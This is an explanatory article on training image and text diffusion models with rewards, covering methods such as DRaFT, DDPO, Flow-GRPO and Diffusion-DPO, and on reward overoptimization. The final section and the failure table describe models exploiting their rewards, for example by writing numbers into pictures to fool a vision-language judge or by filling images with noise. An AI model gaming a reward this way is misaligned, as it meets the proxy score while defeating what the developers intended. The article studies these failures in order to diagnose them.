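# Reward Overoptimization in Image Diffusion Models and What It Means for Aligning Diffusion Language Models

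## What are image and text diffusion models, and what is a reward?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, sound or text by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Since 2023, developers have fine-tuned image diffusion models on rewards, which are numerical scores used as a proxy for what people want from a picture. If this training goes on too long, the score keeps rising while the pictures get worse, a problem called reward overoptimization. Diffusion language models write text by a related process, and developers now train them on rewards too. Whether they will fail in the same way depends on how similar the two processes are and on what the rewards measure.

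### From noise to an image

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes all diffusion models in terms of two opposite processes. A forward process gradually corrupts data until only noise remains, and a learned reverse process turns noise back into data through the same intermediate stages.

For images the corruption is Gaussian noise, a small random number added to every pixel value. At noise level $t$ the corrupted image is

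$$x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t \varepsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and the weights $a_t$ and $s_t$ shift from nearly all image to nearly all noise as $t$ grows. During training the network, called the denoiser, receives $x_t$ and a caption and has to predict $x_0$. Many text-to-image models do this on latents, a compressed grid of numbers that a second network expands into pixels at the end. Latents are continuous, as pixels are, so the same mathematics applies.

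To make a new picture, a sampler starts with a grid of pure noise. The denoiser predicts the clean image, but its first prediction is a blur, roughly the average of every image that could fit the caption. The sampler moves the noisy grid slightly towards this prediction and calls the denoiser again, typically repeating the process for dozens of steps. The layout forms in the early steps, before the texture. The sequence of states from noise to finished picture is called the denoising trajectory. Some samplers add fresh noise at every step. Others are deterministic, so the same caption and starting noise always produce the same picture.

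For reward training, *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also describes the trajectory as a series of decisions. At each step, the model is given the caption, the step number and the current noisy image, and its action is to produce the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward comes only once, for the finished image, so training has to judge every step by that single number.

### From masks to a sentence

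Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. A diffusion language model instead starts from rough output and refines many tokens in parallel (Constantin, 2026, *Inception's Mercury 3*).

Gaussian noise does not suit tokens directly, since there is no token one per cent of the way from "cat" to "sofa". Most large diffusion language models use masks. The forward process replaces more and more tokens with a blank symbol until the whole text is blank, and the denoiser learns to fill the blanks. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, a software framework for training such models, give the standard loss:

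$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[x_t^\ell \text{ is a mask}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^\ell \mid x_t)\right]$$

Here $t$ is a masking level drawn at random between 0 and 1, $L$ is the length of the text, and $p_\theta(x_0^\ell \mid x_t)$ is the probability the denoiser gives to the correct token at position $\ell$. The factor $1/t$ compensates for lightly masked texts having fewer masked tokens to score.

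The negative of this loss is the ELBO, a computable lower bound on the log-probability of the text. Autoregressive models don't need a bound because the product of their next-token probabilities is the exact probability of the text. This calculation doesn't work for a masked model, which can produce the same sentence by filling in its tokens in many different orders. Six tokens can be filled in one at a time in 720 orders, and there are more possibilities if the model fills in several at once.

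Suppose the prompt asks where the cat was, and the model generates a six-token answer, two tokens per step.

| Step | Text before the step | Tokens kept | Text after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | "The", "the" | The □ □ □ the □ |
| 2 | The □ □ □ the □ | "cat", "on" | The cat □ on the □ |
| 3 | The cat □ on the □ | "slept", "sofa" | The cat slept on the sofa |

At step 1, the denoiser returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each of the six positions. Suppose it gives "The" 0.9 in the first position and "the" 0.7 in the fifth, while "sofa", "mat" and "mouse" split the probability in the sixth. The decoder, the procedure that turns predictions into text, draws a token for every position, keeps the two with the highest probabilities and resets the other four to blanks. At step 2, the denoiser runs again on the partly filled row. The two articles narrow the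 options for the other positions, and "cat" and "on" now have the highest probabilities.

Step 3 fills two blanks at once, so the chosen words may not fit together. The denoiser gives separate probabilities for the two positions, so the draw for one cannot depend on the draw for the other. "Slept" goes well with "sofa" and "pounced" goes well with "mouse", but the draws could pair "slept" with "mouse". Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) identifies this independence as a source of local inconsistencies and conflicting grammar. Filling fewer tokens per step reduces the problem but slows generation.

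Many recent models use block diffusion for long texts. They split the text into blocks and denoise one block at a time, from left to right. Yang and colleagues classify LLaDA2.x, a family of models from the Chinese company Ant Group, as block diffusion models.

### Where the two processes differ

Pixel values are continuous, and the score from a neural reward changes smoothly with them. The gradient of the score gives the direction to move each pixel to raise it, and the chain rule carries that gradient back through the sampling steps to the denoiser's weights. A token, however, is chosen from a list, and this choice has no derivative, so the gradient can't pass back through it.

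Image and text diffusion models also get their variety from different sources. An image model starts from new random noise each time, so even a deterministic sampler produces different images for the same caption. A masked language model always starts from the same row of blanks, so its variety has to come from randomly sampling tokens along the way and, with some decoders, from filling the blanks in a random order. If the decoder always picks the most likely token and fills the blanks in a fixed order, the same prompt produces the same text every time. Training that concentrates the token probabilities therefore reduces variety, and there is no random starting noise to restore it.

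The decoder is the other large difference. An image sampler follows a schedule set in advance and cleans every pixel at every step, whereas a text decoder selects which tokens to keep, usually by the denoiser's own confidence. Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues call this selection a critical design aspect in *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*. In *GDSD*, a method for reward training of masked models, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that the probability of a text under the decoder is a product over steps. Each step contributes the probability of selecting those positions and the probability of the tokens placed there. The ELBO uses random masks and leaves out the selection factor, so training on it optimizes a somewhat different distribution from the one that produces the text.

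Most recent diffusion language models fill in masks, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), but Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts from random noise, as image models do. Its noise is discrete, made up of up to 256 random tokens from its vocabulary. At each step, the sampler ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how spread out the predictions are. It accepts tokens in that order, most certain first, until their combined uncertainty reaches a limit, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. Accepted tokens can still change later within the same block. Sampling stops once the predictions are confident and match across two consecutive steps, which takes about 12 steps on average, with a maximum of 48.

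Other researchers keep the Gaussian noise by representing each token as a vector of continuous numbers, adding noise to the vectors, and converting them back to tokens at the end. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) recounts that several such systems appeared in 2022, that the approach nearly died out after 2023, and that it is now returning. One likely reason for the decline was a 2023 estimate by Gulrajani and Hashimoto that a continuous model needed 64 times the training compute of an autoregressive one. The gap between continuous and discrete diffusion has since narrowed. *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Cuturi, 2026) reports a partly continuous 1.7-billion-parameter model that beats discrete diffusion on four of six likelihood-based evaluations, though the model is still small compared with the discrete models in use.

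### Diffusion language models in late 2026

Open diffusion language models grew quickly. LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B established the approach in 2025 with 8 and 7 billion parameters, and by December *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had scaled it to 100 billion. In February 2026, *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added token editing to speed up generation.

Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by converting an existing autoregressive model, Gemma 4, which has 25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active at a time. DiffusionGemma generates 1,479 tokens a second on a single H100 graphics processor, compared with 303 for Gemma 4 with its fastest decoding. The conversion lowers quality somewhat. Scores drop from 88.3 to 69.1 on the competition mathematics test AIME 2026 and from 82.3 to 73.2 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, but only from 96.7 to 96.3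 on grade-school arithmetic. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* attributes the gap partly to a short fine-tuning phase and partly to training that favoured speed.

The leading commercial line is Mercury, from the Californian company Inception. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, Mercury 3, released on October 19, 2026, is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury, takes in up to a million tokens and generates 1,068 tokens a second. It outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks at four to eight times their speed. Inception gives no parameter count, but its *Introducing Mercury 2.5* had already described that earlier version as, to the company's knowledge, the largest diffusion language model ever trained. Luna and Haiku are their makers' fast, cheap models, so diffusion now competes in that class. Tang and colleagues judged in 2026 that diffusion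 models still lag behind the strongest autoregressive models in quality.

Much of the public research on reward training uses far weaker models than these. Tang and colleagues experimented on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, as did Yang and colleagues when they compared training algorithms. Yang and colleagues found that, before any reward training, the two models scored 0.42 and 0.00 per cent respectively on the 2025 AIME. LLaDA2.1-mini, a smaller version of the 100-billion-parameter model, scored 26.67 per cent.

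### Rewards and the KL penalty

What people want from a picture or an answer is hard to write down as a formula, so developers train models on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. The proxy is often a reward model, a neural network that learns from human comparisons. People mark the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and the network learns to give that output the higher score. ImageReward and HPSv3 are reward models for images. He et al. stress that the main weakness of these models is that they learn from a finite set of comparisons and are accurate only for outputs that resemble those in the set. Training a generator on the reward can push its outputs well outside that set.

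The alternative is a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking, for example, whether an answer matches the solution, code passes its tests, or a detector finds the object the caption asked for. He and colleagues observe that such checks are common for language but harder to find for images, where they cover single attributes. Even an exact check can therefore fail to measure most of the image. When they used legible lettering as the only reward, ordinary training produced noisy storefronts with blurred backgrounds. Text has a similar problem, since a check on the final answer gives full reward to a correct answer even when it follows nonsensical reasoning.

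Since the proxy is incomplete, developers want a second opinion. A held-out reward is a score or human rating that played no part in training, and it shows whether quality really rose. They also keep the reference model, the model as it was before reward training, both for comparison and as an anchor. The usual anchor is the KL penalty, which turns the training goal into

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[\tilde R(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

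In this formula, $\pi$ is the model in training (the "policy"), $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of the logarithm of $\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ over the trained model's outputs. It is zero when the two models have the same output distribution and grows as their distributions become more different. The strength β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. At β = 0.1, an output that has become ten times likelier than under the reference model incurs a penalty of about 0.23 points of reward each time it appears. The best possible solution is the tilted distribution, in which each output has its reference probability times $\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$, normalized.

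Developers pursue this goal in several ways, with or without the penalty. Direct reward backpropagation sends the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps to update the model. Policy gradient methods make high-scoring samples more likely without using the reward's gradient. GRPO, a popular example, scores each sample relative to others for the same prompt. DPO trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs and doesn't need a separate reward model.

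### Overoptimization and the failures that resemble it

He and colleagues adopt a formal definition of a proxy that invites trouble. Write $J(\pi, R)$ for the average reward $R$ that a model $\pi$ earns. With $R$ as the true reward, the proxy $\tilde R$ is hackable with respect to the reference model if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde R)$$

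By this definition, a proxy is hackable if some model that does as well as possible on it has a lower true reward than the model before training. Overoptimization can occur without meeting this test. Suppose the reference model earns 6.0 on the true reward, and training raises that to 7.0 and then lets it fall to 6.5 while the proxy keeps rising. The fall from 7.0 to 6.5 is overoptimization. But if the proxy has reached its maximum by then, the definition does not count it as hackable, because the final model still scores above 6.0. The definition also relies on unlimited optimization, which real runs seldom reach, and on a true reward that nobody can compute. In practice, researchers use held-out rewards and human ratings in place of the true reward.

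Several other failures can look like overoptimization in a handful of samples. Curves recorded during training separate them better.

| Failure | Proxy reward | Held-out reward or human rating | Further curve to plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization | Keeps rising | Rises, peaks, then falls | KL divergence from the reference model |
| Reward exploitation | Rises, sometimes in a jump | Stalls or falls | Share of outputs that use the trick |
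| Diversity loss | Rises or stays high | Can stay high | Similarity among outputs for one prompt |
| Training collapse | Falls, often abruptly | Usually falls too | Size of the model updates |

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, is a specific trick for raising the reward, such as the extreme saturation that some image reward models score highly. Overoptimization is the pattern in average rewards, and one or more such tricks may cause it. Diversity loss may not show in either reward curve, because each output can be good on its own while all of them are nearly the same. Its extreme form is mode collapse. These failures can also occur together, as in runs described by He et al. in which the proxy reward rose while image quality and diversity both declined.

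Tang and colleagues attribute training collapse in masked language models to a mismatch between the ELBO and the decoder's real distribution, which makes the updates unstable. A more accurate reward model would not remove this mismatch, so training collapse needs a different fix.

Broken text can also have causes other than rewards. Before its reward training, DiffusionGemma often repeated a token endlessly when its sampler had at most 48 steps. The reward stage, which also included training to use fewer steps, removed most of these loops. A fair comparison therefore uses the same decoder settings for the trained model and the reference model.

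## How is an image diffusion model trained on rewards or preferences?

The choice of training method depends mainly on what kind of feedback the developer has. Direct reward backpropagation needs a differentiable reward, while policy gradients need only a numerical score for each image. If the developer has no reward, only human choices between pairs of images, a version of DPO can learn from those choices.

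### Sending the reward's gradient through the sampler

Images are continuous, so a reward's gradient can travel back through the sampling steps to the denoiser's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, built a method called DRaFT on this. Its objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\tilde R(\text{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\big]$$

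where $\theta$ stands for the denoiser's weights, $c$ for the caption, $x_T$ for the starting noise and "sample" for the whole sampling run. One update works as follows:

1. Draw a caption and a grid of noise.
2. Run the sampler for all 50 steps and decode the latents into pixels.
3. Score the image with the reward model.
4. Apply the chain rule backwards, from the score to the pixels, through the decoder and the sampling steps, to the weights.
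5. Move the weights slightly in the direction that raises the score.

The fourth step normally needs the internal values of all 50 denoiser calls, which take up too much memory. Clark and colleagues stored only the noisy latents that entered each call and recomputed the rest during the backward pass. They also froze the original weights and trained LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$, which change a layer's output from $W_0x$ to $W_0x + BAx$ and have far fewer entries than $W_0$.

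A variant called DRaFT-K still runs all 50 sampling steps, but applies the chain rule only to the last $K$ and treats the latents before them as constants. This throws away information about the early steps, yet it worked better. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model, for 10,000 updates on HPSv2, a reward model of human preferences, and obtained these average scores on test prompts:

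| Steps in the backward pass | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.2695 |
| 50 (full DRaFT) | 0.3033 |
| 30 | 0.3116 |
| 10 | 0.3431 |
| 5 | 0.3500 |
| 1 | 0.3467 |

The likely reason is exploding gradients. Backpropagating through $K$ steps multiplies $K$ matrices of derivatives, and the product can grow very large. Clark and colleagues measured gradients that grew with $K$. Capping the gradient's size very tightly improved the 50-step version a lot, but it still did worse than the one-step version, which performed almost the same under any cap. The gradient's direction may also matter, since for $K$ above 30 it was almost perpendicular to the one-step gradient.

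The denoiser uses the same weights at every step, so a gradient from the last step, which only refines texture, also changes how the model performs the earlier steps and can alter the whole image. Clark and colleagues checked this by applying the LoRA corrections only during the final part of sampling. The images changed substantially only when the corrections were active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps.

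DRaFT-LV, the most efficient version of DRaFT, also uses one step. It adds noise to the finished image, denoises it again and sums the reward gradients over these extra attempts. Using two attempts per image, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 with around 10 per cent more computation, and it reached 0.3536.

ReFL, an earlier method from the team behind ImageReward, stops the sampler at a random late step, has the denoiser predict the clean image in a single call, and scores that prediction. The gradient passes through only that call. In Clark and colleagues' implementation, which stopped at one of the last 20 of 50 steps, ReFL scored 0.3427. If it always stopped at the last step, it would be identical to DRaFT-1. AlignProp, also from 2023, fine-tunes text-to-image models by reward backpropagation too.

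These methods learn quickly because each image provides a direction of improvement as well as a score. DRaFT maximized an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, the policy gradient method described next. However, the reward must be differentiable. Developers can sometimes make it so. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in differentiable form to train a model to make easily compressed images.

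### Treating each denoising step as an action

Some rewards, such as an image's file size in bytes or the number of giraffes in it, have no useful gradient. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO for such rewards. DDPO treats denoising as the series of decisions described earlier, in which the action at the noisy image $x_t$ is the next image, $x_{t-1}$.

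A policy gradient makes rewarded actions more probable, so it needs the probability of each action. The probability of a finished image is out of reach, because many different trajectories could have ended in the same picture and the calculation would have to add them all up. A single step is much easier. The sampler computes a mean $\mu_\theta$ from the denoiser's prediction and adds Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The log-probability of the result is therefore

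$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

Everything on the right is known once the step is over. (Strictly, this is a probability density, since the values are continuous.)

Suppose one latent value has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the sampler draws 0.60. If the finished image earns a high reward, training moves the mean towards 0.60, perhaps to 0.52. Ignoring the constant, the log-probability of drawing 0.60 then rises from −0.50 to −0.32, which makes that draw about 1.2 times as likely. If the reward is low compared with those of other images, training moves the mean away from 0.60. The sampler's random noise produces the variations that training needs to find which ones earn higher rewards.

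Summed over the steps, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; \tilde R(x_0, c)\right]$$

The reward appears only as a multiplier, so any program that returns a number will do. This formula is valid only for images from the current weights, which means generating a new batch after every update. To get several updates out of one batch, Black and colleagues also multiplied each term by the ratio

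$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_\text{old}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

where $\theta_\text{old}$ denotes the weights that generated the batch. The correction becomes inaccurate when the two sets of weights differ too much, so they clipped the ratio to a narrow range around 1.

Black and colleagues tested DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three rewards: small JPEG files, large JPEG files and a high predicted aesthetic rating. DDPO beat reward-weighted regression on all three. This older method fine-tunes the model on its own images, giving more weight to those that score high. It uses the ordinary denoising loss, which only approximates an image's log-probability, whereas DDPO uses the exact log-probability of each denoising step.

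DPOK, a policy gradient method from the same year, adds a KL penalty. Instead of comparing whole images, it compares the trained model with the reference model at every step:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde R(x_0, c) - \beta \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t, c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_t, c)\big)\right]$$

According to Black and colleagues, DPOK's experiments used a single preference reward and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, while DDPO trained on up to 398 prompts at once.

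### GRPO on flow models

Most newer image generators are flow-matching models. They mix image and noise in a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\varepsilon$, and the network predicts the velocity $v = \varepsilon - x_0$, which points from the image to the noise. The sampler follows the velocity backwards without adding randomness, so its steps have no Gaussian distribution to supply the log-probabilities that a policy gradient needs.

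Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by putting randomness back. Their sampler takes steps of the form

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\right]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\Delta t$ is negative because sampling runs from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$. The expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image. Each step removes a little more of this noise than the original sampler would, then adds fresh noise to make up for it. In the limit of small steps, the images at each noise level keep the same overall distribution as before, so the model doesn't need retraining before reward training can begin. Each step is now Gaussian and has a computable probability.

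The amount of noise to add has to be tuned. In tests on rendering written words, Liu and colleagues found that too little noise slowed learning, while too much ruined the images, so every reward was zero. They also found that generating training images in 10 steps, instead of the 40 the finished model uses, made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

For the update itself, Flow-GRPO generates a group of $G$ images for the same caption and gives image $i$ the advantage

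$$A^i = \frac{\tilde R(x_0^i, c) - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

Suppose four images receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training makes the steps behind the first two images less likely and those behind the last two more likely. The group average replaces the second network that other methods train to predict the expected reward. Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506 give exactly the same advantages, so a difference too small for anyone to see can cause a full-sized update.

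The full objective combines the advantage with the ratio from DDPO, now written $\rho_t^i$ for image $i$, and a KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_t^i A^i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t^i,\, 1-\delta,\, 1+\delta)\,A^i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\delta$ sets how far the ratio can move before the reward term stops encouraging further change. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and an image has a positive advantage, the reward term contributes no gradient for a step once that step is more than 1.1 times as likely as it was when the model generated the image. For a negative advantage, this happens once the step is less than 0.9 times as likely. If each batch is used for only one update, the old and new weights are the same when the ratio is computed, so the ratio equals 1 and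 the clip does nothing, as *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out.

The clip limits how far the model moves from the weights that generated the latest batch, but those weights change with each batch. Over a long run, only the KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The penalty is easy to compute because the current and starting models both take Gaussian steps with the same variance. It equals the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance, which is a weighted squared difference between their predicted velocities.

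With these pieces, Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63 to 95 per cent on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. It also raised the model's accuracy at rendering requested words from 59 to 92 per cent.

In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method and applied it to older diffusion models, flow models and video generators. Their objective has the same advantage and clipped ratio but leaves out the KL penalty by default, because they saw little difference without it. Liu and colleagues, however, found that removing the penalty damaged either image quality or variety, depending on the reward. DanceGRPO trains on only a subset of the steps in each trajectory. With several reward models, it normalizes each one's scores separately and adds up the resulting advantages, so a reward with a larger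 scale doesn't dominate.

DanceGRPO also starts every image in a group from the same noise. Xue and colleagues report that different starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training in video generation. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) instead uses different starting noise for each image to get more exploration. Its method, SOLACE, uses GRPO without an outside reward model. It adds noise to the model's own images and rewards the model for identifying that noise accurately.

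Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO give every step of a trajectory the same advantage, even if the random noise at one step decided the result. Much of the later work tries to assign credit more precisely. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in this line of research since mid-2025. BranchGRPO splits a partly denoised image into several continuations and compares their rewards, which shows how much the choices after the split mattered. TempFlow-GRPO also uses branches and weights steps by their noise level. DenseGRPO predicts the clean image at successive steps and credits each step with the change in score. *OP-GRPO* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed to generate images by training on samples from other versions of the model and correcting for the differences between versions.

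### What the two approaches estimate

Backpropagation and policy gradients look very different, but Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that ReFL, DRaFT, DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO can all be written with one common loss. Its target comes from the tilted distribution. At each noise level, the best possible model satisfies

$$\nabla \log p^*_t(x_t) = \nabla \log p_{\text{ref},t}(x_t) + \frac{1}{\beta}\nabla V_t(x_t)$$

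The first term on the right is the direction in which the reference model would denoise. $V_t(x_t)$ measures the final reward expected from the noisy image $x_t$, and its gradient shows how to change $x_t$ to increase that reward. Nobody can compute this gradient exactly, so every method estimates it.

Direct backpropagation uses the reward's own gradient to estimate how to increase the reward. The estimates vary little from sample to sample, but those that rely on predicting the final image in one jump are badly biased while the image is mostly noise, because the prediction is blurry. Policy gradients use the way the reward varies with the sampler's random draws. Their estimates are right on average but become very noisy near the end of sampling, when each draw changes the image only slightly. Lee and colleagues used this analysis to simplify several methods. One of their policy gradient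 designs reached 97 per cent on GenEval with about a fifth of TempFlow-GRPO's estimated training compute. Lee and colleagues also cover newer backpropagation methods, including VGG-Flow, which trains the velocity towards a target shifted by the reward gradient, and SQDF, which takes the gradient from a prediction made one step ahead.

### Training on noised images instead of trajectories

Policy gradient methods have to record each trajectory and calculate the probability of its steps. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) avoids both by using the forward process, which adds noise. The current model generates images with any sampler, and each image receives a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. Training then adds noise to these images, as in ordinary training, so the correct velocity $v$ is known.

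The new part is how bad images contribute. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the velocity predicted by the model that generated the images, and let $b$ be a constant. The method defines two mixtures, written out in *MeanFlowNFT* (2026), which extends the approach to another type of flow model:

$$v^+ = (1-b)\,v_{\text{old}} + b\,v_\theta \qquad\qquad v^- = (1+b)\,v_{\text{old}} - b\,v_\theta$$

Training fits $v^+$ to the good images and $v^-$ to the bad ones, and the reward determines how much each image counts towards each fit. Since $v_\theta$ enters $v^-$ with a minus sign, fitting $v^-$ to a bad image pushes $v_\theta$ away from it. An image with a reward of 1 pulls $v_\theta$ towards it, one with a reward of 0 pushes it away, and one with a reward of 0.5 does neither. Fine-tuning only on the best images would discard the information in the bad ones. *DiffusionNFT* reports being up to 25 times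 as efficient as Flow-GRPO.

### Learning from pairs of images

DPO works from a stored set of captions, each with a preferred image $x^w$ and a rejected image $x^l$. Its derivation starts from the tilted distribution and solves for the reward. If a model $\pi$ is the optimum for some reward, that reward must be

$$\tilde R(x, c) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(x \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

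where $Z(c)$ is the normalizing constant for the caption. DPO also assumes that people prefer one image to another with a probability given by the sigmoid of the difference in reward, so equal rewards mean a 50 per cent chance. The unknown $Z(c)$ cancels in that difference, which leaves the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

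For a diffusion model, these image probabilities are exactly what is unavailable. Diffusion-DPO, the image version, gets around the problem in a few steps, which Lai and colleagues derive. It first replaces the probability of an image with the probability of a whole denoising trajectory. This is a product over steps, so its logarithm is a sum. Next, it picks one step at random and multiplies its term by the number of steps $T$, which gives an upper bound on the loss. Finally, since each step is Gaussian, its log-probability depends on a squared error. Write $e_\theta = \|\hat\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \varepsilon\|^2$ for the trained model's error in predicting the noise in $x_t$, and $e_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's error. The loss becomes

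$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \text{sigmoid}\Big(-\beta T \lambda_t \big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\text{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\text{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)\right]$$

where $\lambda_t$ is a positive weight that depends on the noise level. Each update takes a pair, adds the same noise to both images and runs both models on them, which gives four errors to compare. No sampling is necessary.

Suppose the reference model's errors are 0.30 on the preferred image and 0.31 on the rejected one, and $\beta T\lambda_t$ is 50. Before training, the model is identical to the reference, so the bracket is zero and the sigmoid is 0.5. If training changes the errors to 0.28 and 0.33, the bracket becomes −0.04 and the sigmoid rises to 0.88. But errors of 0.31 and 0.36 would give the same result, even though the model would then be worse than the reference at denoising both images. The loss depends only on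 the difference between the two changes in error, so it can fall without any improvement on the preferred image.

Flow-DPO (2025) adapts DPO to flow models. Training on stored pairs is simple, but it tends to raise the reward less than other methods do. Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS-v2.1, a preference reward. DPO raised the model's score from 0.239 to 0.241, DDPO to 0.297, ReFL to 0.357 and DanceGRPO to 0.365. Since this was the training reward, the scores measure how strongly each method optimizes, not whether the pictures improved. Liu and colleagues likewise found that Flow-GRPO far outperformed Flow-DPO, even when Flow-DPO kept collecting new pairs during training.

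| Family | Needed from the reward | Needed from the model | Origins | Methods from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward backpropagation | A score with a gradient | A differentiable sampler and enough memory for the backward pass | ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | VGG-Flow, SQDF |
| Policy gradients | Any number for a finished image | Random sampling steps with computable probabilities | DDPO, DPOK | Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO, BranchGRPO, TempFlow-GRPO, DenseGRPO, OP-GRPO, SOLACE |
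| Forward-process training | A number scaled to between 0 and 1 | Finished images from any sampler, and the usual velocity prediction | Reward-weighted regression | DiffusionNFT, MeanFlowNFT |
| Preference pairs | No score, only a preferred and a rejected image | Denoising errors from the trained model and the reference model | Diffusion-DPO | Flow-DPO |

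## How did image models exploit their reward models?

The trick a model learns depends mostly on what its reward measures. Each common type of reward has its own typical exploits.

| Type of reward | What earns a high score | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|
| Preference or aesthetic model | A picture that people would probably like | Extreme colours, excess detail, one style for many prompts |
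| Vision-language judge | A picture whose description matches the prompt | The right words written into the picture |
| Object detector | The requested objects in the right number, colour and place | Bare or missing backgrounds |
| Text reader | Lettering that matches the prompt | Oversized lettering and little else |

### The first cases

Black and colleagues saw two exploits while training Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO. In one, the reward favored large JPEG files, and the model first added sharp edges and fine noise, which compress badly. Eventually the animals named in the prompts disappeared and only noise remained. The reward did not depend on content, so losing the animals did not lower it.

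In the other run, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals. LLaVA, a language model that also takes images as input, judged each picture, and the reward was high when its answer matched the prompt. The image model wrote something like the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Vision models often give more weight to a written label than to the object that carries it, which is the weakness behind typographic attacks. DDPO does not search for such exploits. Presumably a few samples contained letter-like marks by chance and scored above average, and training then made those marks more common.

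Black and colleagues don't say how long they trained for these two pictures. In another run, on ImageReward with the prompt "four wolves in the park", overoptimization began within 25,000 scored images, when the score from a separate aesthetic model started to fall, though the damage was mild. They chose the sample pictures in their main comparison by hand from the last checkpoint before quality deteriorated, so those pictures show DDPO at its best.

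Clark and colleagues trained the same base model by direct reward backpropagation. When the reward was an aesthetic score and the prompts were 45 animal names, the images improved at first, but within 2,000 updates they became nearly identical high-scoring animals. Training longer on HPSv2 or PickScore, another preference model, made the images less varied and less photographic. A model trained on a mixture of preference rewards sometimes drew elaborate pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. When the reward was CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, the score rose but image quality degraded after many steps.

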